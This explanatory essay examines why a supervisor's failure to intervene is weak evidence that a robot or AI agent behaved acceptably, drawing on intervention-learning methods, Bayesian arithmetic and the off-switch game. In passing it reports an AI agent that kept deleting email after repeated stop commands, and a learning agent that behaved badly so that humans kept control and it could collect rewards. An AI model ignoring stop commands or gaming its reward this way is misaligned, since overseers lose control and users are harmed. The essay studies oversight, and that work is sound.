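# Why the absence of human intervention is weak evidence that an agent's behavior was acceptable

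## What can it mean when a supervisor does not intervene?

In supervision by intervention, a machine or program carries out a task on its own while a person watches and steps in only when something looks wrong. Safety drivers supervise test cars this way, remote operators supervise delivery robots, and programmers supervise software agents that write and run code. This takes far less effort than steering the machine or grading its every move. It also leaves a record of when the person stepped in, which engineers use to judge how well the machine performs and to train its next version. When the machine works well, most of the record consists of stretches in which the person did nothing. A person can fail to step in for many reasons besides being satisfied, so those stretches don't all show approval.

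The robot, car or program is usually called the agent, and the person who watches it and can take control, stop it or reject its action is the supervisor. An intervention is any act by the supervisor that overrides, stops or corrects the agent. A non-intervention is a stretch of the agent's behavior during which the supervisor could have intervened but did not.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical case in which an expert driver helps train a controller for a rally car. The expert monitors the car much as a motorist monitors cruise control, takes over on sensing a skid, brings the car back to the track and returns control. The paper assumes that whatever the car did while the expert left it alone was "good enough". In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), the supervisor has only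 an emergency stop, which can end a behavior but cannot demonstrate a better one.

The data recorded in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) show whether a supervisor intervened, but not why they didn't. A person accompanies a robot, and five times a second the system stores the situation, the action the robot chose, the person's action if there was one, whether the person intervened, and the situation that followed.

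Four machine learning terms describe what happens to these entries afterwards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation, and training changes that rule. A label marks an example with the answer a learning method should reproduce, such as "acceptable" for a stretch of driving. A reward is a number that scores a single step. Pronovost and colleagues use −1 when the supervisor presses the stop and 0 otherwise. A learned value is the agent's estimate of how good an action or situation is in the longer run. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) uses a common version, the future reward the agent expects after taking an action, with later rewards counting for less. Pulling out to overtake may bring no immediate penalty but still deserve a low value if collisions tend to follow.

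### A delivery vehicle in ten-second windows

For example, a small self-driving vehicle might deliver groceries while a supervisor in a control room watches the street through its cameras. The supervisor can steer the vehicle with a joystick or press a stop button. If we divide the drive into ten-second windows, the vehicle's behavior in each window is either acceptable or unacceptable, and the supervisor either intervenes or does not.

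A window is acceptable if a careful reviewer would pass it, given the full recording, the operator's driving rules and as much time as necessary. This definition does not depend on the supervisor's reaction. If "acceptable" meant "the supervisor let it pass", every window without an intervention would be acceptable by definition. Reviewers make mistakes too, and hardly any operator could afford to review every window this way, but the standard gives the word a fixed meaning.

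The choice of window length affects the results, because the same drive has a larger share of unacceptable windows when the windows are longer. If a minute of driving contains one bad swerve, that makes one of six ten-second windows unacceptable, or the whole minute if the window is one minute long. Rates from records divided in different ways are therefore not directly comparable.

### Reasons for doing nothing

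The entry "no intervention" is the same in all of these cases:

- The supervisor watched the vehicle pass a cyclist, judged the gap wide enough and was content.
- The vehicle cut a corner across a strip of grass. The supervisor saw it and decided that taking over was not worth the effort.
- The vehicle began to drift toward the curb, and the supervisor held back to see whether it would straighten out by itself.
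- The supervisor was looking at a phone.
- The supervisor was looking at the right screen but took a child between two parked cars for a shadow.
- The supervisor realized that the vehicle was running a red light only when it had already crossed.
- The supervisor saw the danger in time, but the connection had failed and the stop button did nothing.

Of these supervisors, only the one who watched the cyclist approved of what the vehicle did. The one who mistook the child for a shadow may feel just as satisfied, but that satisfaction is based on a misperception of the scene.

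*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the preconditions for an intervention. The relevant cues must be available to the supervisor, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. The supervisor must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some action must be feasible in the circumstances. When a supervisor deliberately takes over, then, something caught their attention, they thought it called for action, and they were able to act. Doing nothing is much weaker evidence, because it can mean either that all was well or that just one of the preconditions was not met.

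Tolerance and waiting are hard to interpret because the supervisor has seen the behavior and chosen not to intervene. Whether a tolerated flaw makes the window unacceptable depends on the standard. If the operator's rules don't cover jerky braking, a window in which the supervisor tolerates it is still acceptable. Driving on the grass when the rules forbid it is unacceptable, even if a tired supervisor lets it pass.

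A supervisor who is waiting may not yet have judged the agent's behavior. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe supervisors who could see an agent slowly making a mistake and may have held back in case it recovered. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, suggest that people may give a robot "the benefit of the doubt" until it is clearly about to fail. If the agent recovers, the log does not record the supervisor's worry. The recovery also does not settle whether drifting off course was acceptable, since the same drift might have ended badly if a pedestrian had been at the curb.

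When a supervisor recognizes a problem late, the record may well show an intervention, but only after the point where the problem began. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path while the supervisor steps in just before it hits a tree. If the record is divided into ten-second windows, the veering might fill one window and the rescue the next. The window in which the problem began would then show no intervention.

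A stretch in which the stop button was dead is not, strictly, a non-intervention, because nobody could have intervened. But a log with a single yes-or-no mark does not separate "did not" from "could not", so anyone who trains on the log treats both alike. Software agents have the same problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures of deployed AI agents into categories that include errors nobody noticed before they had an effect, visible errors that left no meaningful chance to stop them, and attempts to stop an agent that did not restore human control. In one case, a software agent kept deleting a person's email after repeated commands to stop.

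Even when a supervisor is satisfied, the meaning of their silence depends on a convention. Cederborg and colleagues asked people to comment on the moves of a Pac-Man character. They told one group that the character would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and another that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. A supervisor told to step in only when something is wrong works under a version of the first convention, which is why it seems so natural to read non-intervention as approval. But the convention only covers silence that the supervisor means as a signal, so it doesn't apply when the supervisor was silent because they were looking at a phone.

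### The two-by-two table

Suppose the delivery vehicle drives for 1,000 windows, a little under three hours, and a reviewer later goes through all of them. The numbers here are invented.

| | Intervention | No intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 19 (unnecessary interventions) | 931 (rightly left alone) | 950 |
| Unacceptable | 30 (caught) | 20 (misses) | 50 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

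A miss is unacceptable behavior that drew no intervention, whatever the cause. Four rates follow from the table:

- The prevalence, p, is how often unacceptable behavior occurs: 50 of 1,000 windows, or 5%.
- The miss rate, m, is the share of unacceptable behavior that draws no intervention: 20 of 50, or 40%.
- The unnecessary intervention rate, f, is the share of acceptable behavior that draws an intervention anyway: 19 of 950, or 2%.
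- The false omission rate is the share of windows without intervention that were in fact unacceptable: 20 of 951, or about 2.1%.

The miss rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse because both count the same 20 windows, but they divide by different totals. An operator who reports that 98% of the untouched windows were fine and a critic who reports that the supervisor missed 40% of the problems are both correctly describing the same drive.

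Without the reviewer, the operator would have only the bottom row, which shows 49 windows with an intervention and 951 without. The operator could quickly recheck the 49 and separate the 30 problems from the 19 false alarms. But the 20 misses are scattered among the other 951 windows, which nobody would have a reason to recheck. The operator therefore could not calculate m from the log alone, and m determines how strongly a non-intervention indicates acceptable behavior.

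Non-intervention is evidence of acceptability whenever acceptable windows go without intervention at a higher rate than unacceptable ones, or when 1 − f is greater than m. This usually holds, because most supervisors are at least somewhat more likely to act when something is wrong. In the example the two rates are 98% and 40%, so about 97.9% of untouched windows are acceptable, compared with 95% of all windows. Most of that 97.9% reflects how well the vehicle drove to begin with, since the absence of intervention adds only about three percentage points.

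With f held fixed, the evidence weakens as m rises. If m were zero, a non-intervention would guarantee that the window was acceptable. Anyone who treats every stretch without an intervention as approved in effect assumes that m is zero. If the supervisor has fallen asleep, m is 100% and f is zero, so the absence of interventions in the log is no evidence about how well the vehicle drove.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

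Two supervisors can watch the same screen with the same care and still miss problems at different rates. Psychologists describe this difference with signal detection theory, which covers how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI systems as this kind of task.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the example of two doctors who look for tumors in scans. The first reports a tumor on slight suspicion, reasoning that a false alarm leads only to a routine biopsy. The second thinks unnecessary surgery is very harmful, so reports only what looks nearly certain and trusts the next check-up to find the rest. Even if both doctors read scans equally well, the second will miss more tumors and send fewer healthy people to surgery. The doctors differ in their response criterion, which is how much evidence an observer requires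 before reporting a problem or acting on it. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell a problem from normal. Blurring the scans would lower both doctors' sensitivity, because healthy and diseased tissue would look more alike, and neither doctor could restore it by becoming stricter or laxer.

The standard measure of sensitivity, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, is written d′ and compares the share of real signals that the observer reports with the share of false alarms. In the terms used for the vehicle,

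d′ = z(1 − m) − z(f),

where z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve. The supervisor in the table, with m at 40% and f at 2%, has a d′ of about 2.3. Suppose the operator now says that nobody will complain about late groceries, and the supervisor starts to step in on weaker suspicion, so that f rises to 10%. If d′ stays at 2.3, m falls to about 15%. Over the same 1,000 windows there would be roughly 8 misses in place of 20, and 95 unnecessary interventions in place of 19. The supervisor's eyesight and skill have not changed, nor has the vehicle's driving, yet each non-intervention has become better evidence.

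This scheme fits some of the reasons for doing nothing well. Tolerating a flaw or waiting for a recovery amounts to a high criterion, and a dirty camera lens lowers sensitivity. But a supervisor who is looking at a phone has no evidence to compare with a criterion, and one who presses a dead stop button has correctly decided to intervene but can't. Both cases still count as misses in m, so a high miss rate does not by itself show that the supervisor has poor judgment.

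## How do learning algorithms turn non-intervention into training data?

An engineer who wants to train the next version of the delivery vehicle has 49 windows in which the supervisor stepped in and 951 in which nobody did. The 49 are easy to use because the supervisor's driving shows what the vehicle could have done instead. The supervisor gave no explicit feedback on the other 951, which make up 95% of the data. The engineer can discard them or count them as acceptable driving. Methods for learning from interventions differ largely in how they handle these windows, and each relies on its own assumption about misses.

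### Discarding the untouched stretches

Most of these methods grew out of imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. If the agent learns only from recordings of the expert, a small error can lead it into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, addresses this by letting the agent act and recording what the expert would do in each situation the agent reaches. Human experts find this difficult because, when driving for example, they adjust their steering to how the car responds, and under DAgger the car often doesn't respond to their steering.

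*HG-DAgger* ("human-gated" DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the expert decide when to take control. The agent drives until the expert sees it enter an unsafe situation, then the expert steers back to safety and returns control. Only the expert's actions during these interventions go into the training data. On a test car that had to weave between simulated parked vehicles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a policy trained on recordings alone had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that these test drives were too few to support firm conclusions.

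For the delivery vehicle, HG-DAgger would discard all 951 untouched windows, including the 20 misses. If the vehicle runs a red light and the supervisor misses it, the vehicle isn't trained to copy that mistake, but it gets no correction either and may keep running red lights until somebody notices. HG-DAgger therefore doesn't treat untouched driving as good, but it depends on the supervisor catching each kind of mistake at some point. According to a footnote in the paper, the method does not suit tasks where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations.

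The timing of interventions also affects a safety limit that HG-DAgger learns. The agent consists of several neural networks, and the algorithm treats disagreement among them as doubt. It logs the doubt at each takeover and averages the last quarter of the entries. This average is the limit, and situations with less doubt count as safe. In simulation, cars that started in such situations had about one-twelfth as many collisions per meter as cars that started above the limit. But a problem the supervisor misses adds no entry to the log, and the doubt logged at a late takeover may be higher than at a prompt one, which would raise the limit. Kelly and colleagues found that a fairly small increase in the limit made dangerous parts of the road count as safe.

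Discarding the stretches without intervention causes a problem even when the supervisor misses nothing. Spencer and colleagues give a small artificial example. An agent can turn right, which is fine, or left, into a spot where the expert always takes over and shows the way out. Suppose the agent turns left every time but has learned to copy the rescue perfectly. HG-DAgger's measure covers only the rescues, so the agent makes no errors by that measure, even though the expert still has to step in on every run.

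### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, first presented Expert Intervention Learning in 2020, and the rally-car paper of 2021 extends it. The method uses the untouched stretches as well as the rescues, which requires a model of what the expert means by leaving the car alone:

1. The expert regards a certain region of situations and actions as good enough.
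2. While the car stays in that region, the expert does nothing, even if they would have driven differently.
3. As soon as the car leaves the region, the expert takes over and brings it back.

Such an expert never intervenes unnecessarily and never misses anything, so f and m are both zero. The region is the expert's own and need not match the operator's rules. A supervisor who tolerates driving on the grass therefore still fits the model, but one who is looking at a phone does not.

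The algorithm learns a score, Q(s, a), for taking action a in situation s. The score is a cost, so lower is better, and the car always picks the action with the lowest score. A threshold B separates good enough from bad. The log then supplies three sets of constraints:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the steps the expert left alone, except the last few before a takeover.
- Q(s, a) > B for those last few steps.
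- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) during the takeover, where a is the expert's action and a′ is any other action the car could have taken.

Training penalizes each violation in proportion to its size. With B at 0, the value Spencer and colleagues used, an untouched step with a score of 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.3, while one with a score of −0.3 adds none. Untouched steps are therefore treated only as acceptable, not as ideal. But this applies to every untouched step, so training pushes the score of a missed red light below B just as hard as the score of a well-judged pass around a cyclist. After each round of driving, the algorithm retrains on the data from all rounds so far, so a mislabeled step stays in the data.

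Spencer and colleagues counted the last 15 steps before a takeover, about three meters of driving for their car, as bad. They chose 15 because the car's planner looks 15 steps ahead, so the car has usually been heading for the bad state for that long. They judged this to be much longer than the expert's reaction time. If a supervisor took longer than 15 steps to react, the start of the mistake would be labeled good enough.

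They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. The human expert was told to intervene as consistently as possible, based on collisions and jerky steering. The table shows how many samples (recorded steps) each method needed before the car reliably avoided collisions, and how the car drove after 24 rounds of training.

| | Expert samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
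|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger reached collision-free driving with less data than Expert Intervention Learning and kept slightly farther from obstacles, but its car weaved. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to its training data, because interventions are abrupt and an agent that sees little else learns to steer abruptly. Expert Intervention Learning also learned from the stretches without intervention, which gave it examples of acceptable smooth driving. In simulation, it also needed fewer samples than HG-DAgger.

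The test was small, with one corner and one carefully instructed expert, but the assumption is appealing because untouched driving is plentiful, takes no extra effort from the supervisor, and is mostly fine when the supervisor is paying attention. Spencer and colleagues add that supervision "still requires alertness", and in a further experiment an inconsistent expert limited how well the car could learn to drive.

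### Rewards for being left alone

Copying a rescue makes sense only if the rescue was skillful. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car should learn to avoid situations that call for such braking, not to brake that way itself. The method gives a reward of −1 to the step before an intervention and 0 to every other step. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which an agent looks for the behavior that earns the most reward over time. The supervisor's actions need not be good, as long as the timing of the interventions gives some indication of how badly the agent is doing.

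For their mathematical analysis, Luo and colleagues use an equivalent version in which every step without an intervention receives a reward of 1. This version makes explicit that the agent gets full reward whenever nobody intervenes, whether the supervisor was satisfied or not paying attention.

Luo and colleagues allow for mistakes by the supervisor. In their simulations, the supervisor uses an internal estimate of how good each action is to compare the agent's action with their own. If the agent's action is worse by more than a set margin, the supervisor intervenes with probability β, typically 0.95. Otherwise, they intervene with probability 1 − β. In the notation of the delivery vehicle example, m and f both equal 1 − β, which is typically 5%. The analysis requires β to be greater than 0.5, which is equivalent to 1 − f being greater than m. Non-intervention counts as evidence only if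 this condition holds.

These simulated misses are unusually harmless because the supervisor's random choice at each step is independent of the others. A problem that lasts three steps goes unnoticed with probability 0.05³, or about once in 8,000 cases, whereas a person who looks away for those three steps misses it every time.

Under these conditions, the timing of interventions was very informative. In a task where a simulated hand had to turn a pen to a target position, agents averaged 78 points when interventions followed the supervisor's judgment and 35 when they came at random, on a scale where 100 matches the reference expert. Agents learned less well when the simulated supervisor's judgment was poor. In a test with a human supervisor, a physical robot arm learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

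### Weighting the data by its distance from an intervention

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that trains robot arms while they work. The robot learns by imitating recorded actions, including its own. Sirius sorts the data into human demonstrations, human interventions, robot actions shortly before an intervention, and all other robot actions. It then weights the data so that interventions make up half of the training data, whatever their original share, and gives the actions shortly before an intervention a weight of zero.

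Suppose a record consists of 10% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% pre-intervention actions and 75% other robot actions. Reweighting leaves demonstrations at 10%, raises interventions to 50%, drops pre-intervention actions to zero and reduces the other robot actions to 40%. Each intervention step then has five times its original weight, and each of the other robot actions has about half. The robot still learns to copy those other actions, on the grounds that a robot working by itself "usually performs reasonable behaviors".

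Sirius also excludes the 15 steps before each takeover, but for a different reason from Spencer and colleagues. Liu and colleagues found that their operator took about two seconds to react, and the robot performs roughly 15 actions in that time. The exclusion therefore deals with problems that the operator noticed late, but not with those the operator never noticed.

Two features of the system limit the damage from missed errors. The human-robot teams always completed the task in the end, so the data would include missed errors that left the task achievable but not ones that ruined it. Liu and colleagues also tested ways to save memory by discarding old trials. One strategy favored keeping successful trials without any intervention, but the only strategy that matched or beat keeping everything discarded the least-corrected trials first. In one task it needed only 15% of the data, so for this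 robot, at least, a large share of the data without interventions was expendable. Liu and colleagues suggest that trials with many interventions cover a wider range of situations.

### Spreading values to untouched steps

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, state the assumption most directly: "lack of intervention indicates alignment with human preferences". Their method uses no rewards. When the supervisor takes over, it assigns a value of +1 to the supervisor's action and −1 to the action the agent was about to take. Untouched steps get no label of their own. The algorithm fills in their values from what came next, by pulling the value of each step toward

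γ × (the highest value of any action in the next situation),

where γ is a discount slightly below 1.

If γ is 0.9, the value of a step that leads to a situation with a +1 action moves toward 0.9, the value of the step before it toward 0.81, and the value of a step ten places before the +1 action toward 0.35. A few takeovers can therefore give values to a long stretch of driving that nobody commented on. Peng and colleagues tested the method in several simulated environments, including the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and it learned much faster than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

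When the supervisor takes over, the supervisor's action has a value of +1 and the agent's has −1, and the formula passes only the higher value back to the previous step. Even the step that led the agent into trouble therefore moves toward a high value, because a good way out existed. This is reasonable if the agent has since learned that way out. An error the supervisor missed also gets its value from whatever followed it, and nothing in the data marks it as bad.

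Peng and colleagues tried something close to rewarding the supervisor's actions and punishing the agent's, but the agent learned nothing useful. The algorithm could not apply the punishment because the supervisor had overridden the agent's action, so nobody knew where it would have led. That left only the rewards for human control, which the agent could collect by behaving badly enough that the human never gave back control.

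### When silence means disapproval

All of these methods except HG-DAgger treat non-intervention as a sign that the agent's behavior was acceptable. Cederborg and colleagues told trainers what silence meant in their Pac-Man experiment, but trainers without such instructions adopt different conventions. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues asked people to train a cartoon dog to chase rats off a field. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Silence means disapproval from a trainer who mainly rewards correct moves, because the trainer withholds the reward after a wrong one, but it means approval from a trainer who mainly punishes.

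Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, turn this into a probability model. The trainer judges whether a move was correct and gets it wrong with probability ε. After a move they consider correct, they stay silent with probability μ₊, and after one they consider wrong, with probability μ₋. The chance of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct move, and
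- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong one.

A trainer who mainly rewards might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, and would then stay silent after 14% of correct moves and 86% of wrong ones. Swapping μ₊ and μ₋ gives a trainer who mainly punishes and stays silent after 86% of correct moves and 14% of wrong ones. Loftin and colleagues built learning algorithms on this model, including one that estimates the trainer's habits during training. In their user studies, these algorithms needed less feedback than algorithms that treat feedback as a numerical reward to maximize.

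A supervisor who can only intervene never rewards anything, so μ₊ is 1. The chance of silence after a wrong move is then the miss rate:

m = ε + (1 − ε)μ₋.

A supervisor who misjudges 5% of what they see and lets 20% of recognized problems pass has a miss rate of 24%. Expert Intervention Learning in effect sets the first two rates to zero.

Very few people trained mainly by punishment when they had the choice. In the first two studies, they did so in 6 of 227 training sessions, while 125 sessions relied mainly on rewards and 93 used both. Some participants came from dog-training groups, where rewarding is the custom. But a third study used paid online workers and sometimes replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow, and trainers still relied mainly on punishment in only 4 of 519 sessions. In about 15% of sessions in the first study, trainers finished with a different strategy from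 the one they started with.

Supervision by intervention thus requires people to communicate in a way they rarely choose. Clear instructions can probably make up for much of that, and they matter more because the choice of reward values can hide the problem. Loftin and colleagues point out that if silence counts as 0, an agent can't tell whether its behavior was good enough, since 0 is better than −1 but +1 might have been available. Luo and colleagues' reward scheme removes this ambiguity for the agent by making 0 the highest possible reward.

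### Recent methods

The newest work mostly builds on these ideas. For example, the emergency-stop study by Pronovost and colleagues (2026) uses essentially the same reward as Luo and colleagues. Some methods model or correct for a supervisor's lapses, but the simpler assumption remains common. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) review the field and object mainly to the workload, because a human who decides when to step in has to watch the screen throughout training.

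Their own method shifts that decision to the robot. The supervisor first watches a few runs and intervenes when needed, and the algorithm learns from these interventions to estimate when the supervisor would want to step in. Afterwards, the robot asks for help whenever the estimate is high enough. The algorithm spreads its estimates to steps without interventions much as Peng and colleagues do. But once the robot decides when to ask, nobody needs to watch the rest of the time. A stretch without intervention then shows only that the estimate stayed below the threshold, which is weaker evidence of acceptable behavior than an attentive supervisor choosing not to intervene.

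*Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), warns against treating fewer interventions as a goal in itself, because withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe. It also calls for direct evidence that a task has succeeded. In its running example, a robot has to find a cup, wash it and put it away. The robot may perform every motion correctly and still leave the cup dirty, so somebody or something has to check that the cup is clean.

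## How much evidence does non-intervention give?

An engineer with 951 uncorrected windows can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how likely any one of them is to contain a problem. The inputs are the prevalence p, the miss rate m and the unnecessary intervention rate f.

Unacceptable windows without an intervention make up pm of the whole drive, and acceptable windows without an intervention make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that an uncorrected window was unacceptable is then

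pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Suppose that p is 5%, f is 2%, and m is 30% for a fairly alert supervisor. The formula gives 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.931), or about 1.6%, down from the engineer's estimate of 5% before looking at the log. If the supervisor misses 80% of problems, the chance falls only to about 4.1%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. In this example the odds that a window is acceptable start at 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and a non-intervention multiplies them by

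(1 − f) / m.

| Miss rate m | Factor | Odds of acceptability afterwards | Chance the window was unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 1,862 to 1 | 0.05% |
| 10% | 9.8 | 186 to 1 | 0.5% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 62 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 23 to 1 | 4.1% |
| 98% | 1 | 19 to 1 | 5% |

At 98%, m equals 1 − f, and a non-intervention carries no information.

The factor depends far more on m than on f. If f rises from 2% to 10% while m stays at 30%, the factor drops only from 3.3 to 3.0. An intervention is much stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the window was unacceptable by (1 − m) / f, which is 35 when m is 30% and f is 2%. If the chance of a problem starts at 5%, one intervention raises it to about 65%, while one non-intervention lowers it to 1.6%.

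The starting odds matter too. If the same supervisor watches an early prototype that misbehaves in 30% of windows, about 11.6% of the uncorrected windows are bad. That figure assumes m stays at 30% however common problems are, although people tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. It also assumes somebody has measured m with an audit.

### Long records

One window is weak evidence, but most records contain thousands. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the vehicle has a particular flaw, which makes it pass too close to every open car door. It has now passed ten open doors and the supervisor has not stepped in. (The calculations here leave out unnecessary interventions to keep the arithmetic simple.)

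If the supervisor misses each bad pass independently with a probability of 30%, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 169,000. After ten passes without an intervention, the engineer's suspicion should fall from 10% to less than one in a million. With enough driving, even a poor supervisor can provide strong evidence. If the miss rate is 80%, the chance of fifty misses in a row is about 1 in 70,000. This is a good argument for trusting long clean records when the misses are independent.

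But the camera may be mounted where it can't show the gap between the vehicle and the door. A supervisor who misses the first bad pass for that reason will miss all of them. Suppose that one possible flaw in five is invisible to the supervisor, and that the engineer can't tell whether the open-door flaw is among them. If the flaw exists, the chance of n passes without an intervention is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ.

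However large n gets, this never falls below 0.2, so the record can never multiply the odds of acceptability by more than 5.

| Passes without intervention | Suspicion if misses are independent | Suspicion if one flaw in five is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.2% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 2.2% |

After about five passes, more driving under the same supervisor adds almost nothing.

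The average miss rate hides the effect of a blind spot. The supervisor with the blind spot misses 44% of bad passes on average, while a colleague misses 80% of them at random. From the eighth pass onward, the colleague's record is nevertheless the stronger evidence. The chance of missing all of 20 bad passes is about 1% for the colleague and 20% for the supervisor with the blind spot. The strength of a long record depends on the average of mⁿ across the possible flaws, and the flaws with the highest miss rates soon dominate that average. Averaging m first and then raising the result to the power n overstates the evidence whenever some flaws are harder to see than others.

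Misses can also cluster in time. If the vehicle passed all ten doors while the supervisor was on the phone, the ten passes give little more evidence than one would.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes the same kind of floor in cryptography. Encryption software often checks whether a number is prime by running a test many times. Each round wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so the probability that k rounds all accept it should be at most 4⁻ᵏ. But a stray memory error can change the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of such an error at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for software that has spent a month in memory. By the 21st round, this is the larger of the two risks, and further rounds barely reduce the total.

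Gunn and colleagues also show that a long run of agreement can become suspicious. In their model of police line-ups, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One line-up in a hundred is so badly arranged that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses, never reaches 95% and then declines. This happens because fallible witnesses rarely all agree, so the longer they do, the more likely it is that the line-up was bad. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud that acquitted a defendant whom all the judges condemned.

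A log with no interventions can be suspicious for the same reason. If f is 2%, a supervisor would watch 300 windows (50 minutes) of flawless driving without intervening only about 0.2% of the time. If there was initially a 1% chance that the supervisor was asleep or the screen had frozen, such a log raises that chance to about 81%.

Philosophers discuss the general problem under the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, describes a common view on which absence counts when we would strongly expect to find evidence if there were any. Brewer objects that scientists who study the distant past also rely on absence where they had no such expectation. On Brewer's account, they are justified because the appeal to absence gives them a framework for investigating their other assumptions. The odds factor requires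 a weaker expectation than the common view does, since even an m of 80% leaves a little evidence. But Brewer's point applies to the 300 quiet windows, which are a good reason to check the screen and the supervisor.

### No interventions at all

An operator may report that a vehicle completed 1,000 windows without any intervention. Doctors face a similar situation when an operation has not yet led to a complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut now known as the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

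The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no event in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. For 1,000 windows, the limit is 0.3%.

The rule assumes that somebody would have recorded every event. That is reasonable for deaths during surgery. But an operator who counts interventions is counting only the problems that the supervisor caught, which occur at a rate of r(1 − m). The limit on the true rate is therefore

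3 / (n(1 − m)).

With m at 30%, the limit for 1,000 windows rises from 0.3% to 0.43%, and with m at 80% it rises to 1.5%. To show that fewer than one window in 10,000 is unacceptable, the operator would need about 83 hours of driving without an intervention under a perfect supervisor, 119 hours if m is 30% and 417 hours if m is 80%. For problems that the supervisor cannot see, m is 100% and no amount of driving sets a limit.

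The limit is a cautious upper bound, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a bound in later calculations can backfire, and recommends a Bayesian estimate that starts from everything already known. The starting point, or prior, matters because even the standard "neutral" priors give different results. After 1,000 cases without an event, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 0.1%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives about 0.05%. An explicit prior also lets the engineer state a suspicion about invisible flaws, which a long clean record would otherwise hide.

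### When leaving the robot running does mean approval

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contains a well-known argument that non-intervention can be conclusive. It analyzes a game between a human and a robot built to do what is best for the human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

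A rational human who knows U lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. The paper gives the robot's reasoning as "If H doesn't switch me off, then a must be good for H", where H is the human and a is the action. In the notation of the delivery vehicle example, m and f are both zero and the odds factor is infinite.

The game is meant to show why such a robot would leave its off switch working. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because Alice accepts 60% of the time, with an average benefit of 30, and refuses the bookings she would regret.

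This argument is sound, and its premises are sometimes close to true. If an assistant drafts an email and the user reads it carefully before it goes out, the user's consent means a great deal. A person who watches a moving vehicle is in a different position:

- The human in the game knows what the action is worth, while a supervisor has to judge it from a screen.
- The human acts on that knowledge without error.
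- The robot announces the action and waits, so the human can't be too late.
- The human always looks. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a more general model in which the human can choose to trust the AI instead of checking, recovers the off-switch game by assuming that the human always checks when asked.
- Checking costs the human nothing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax the assumption that the human never errs. They point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. Their model of an imperfect human lets an action go ahead with probability

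1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

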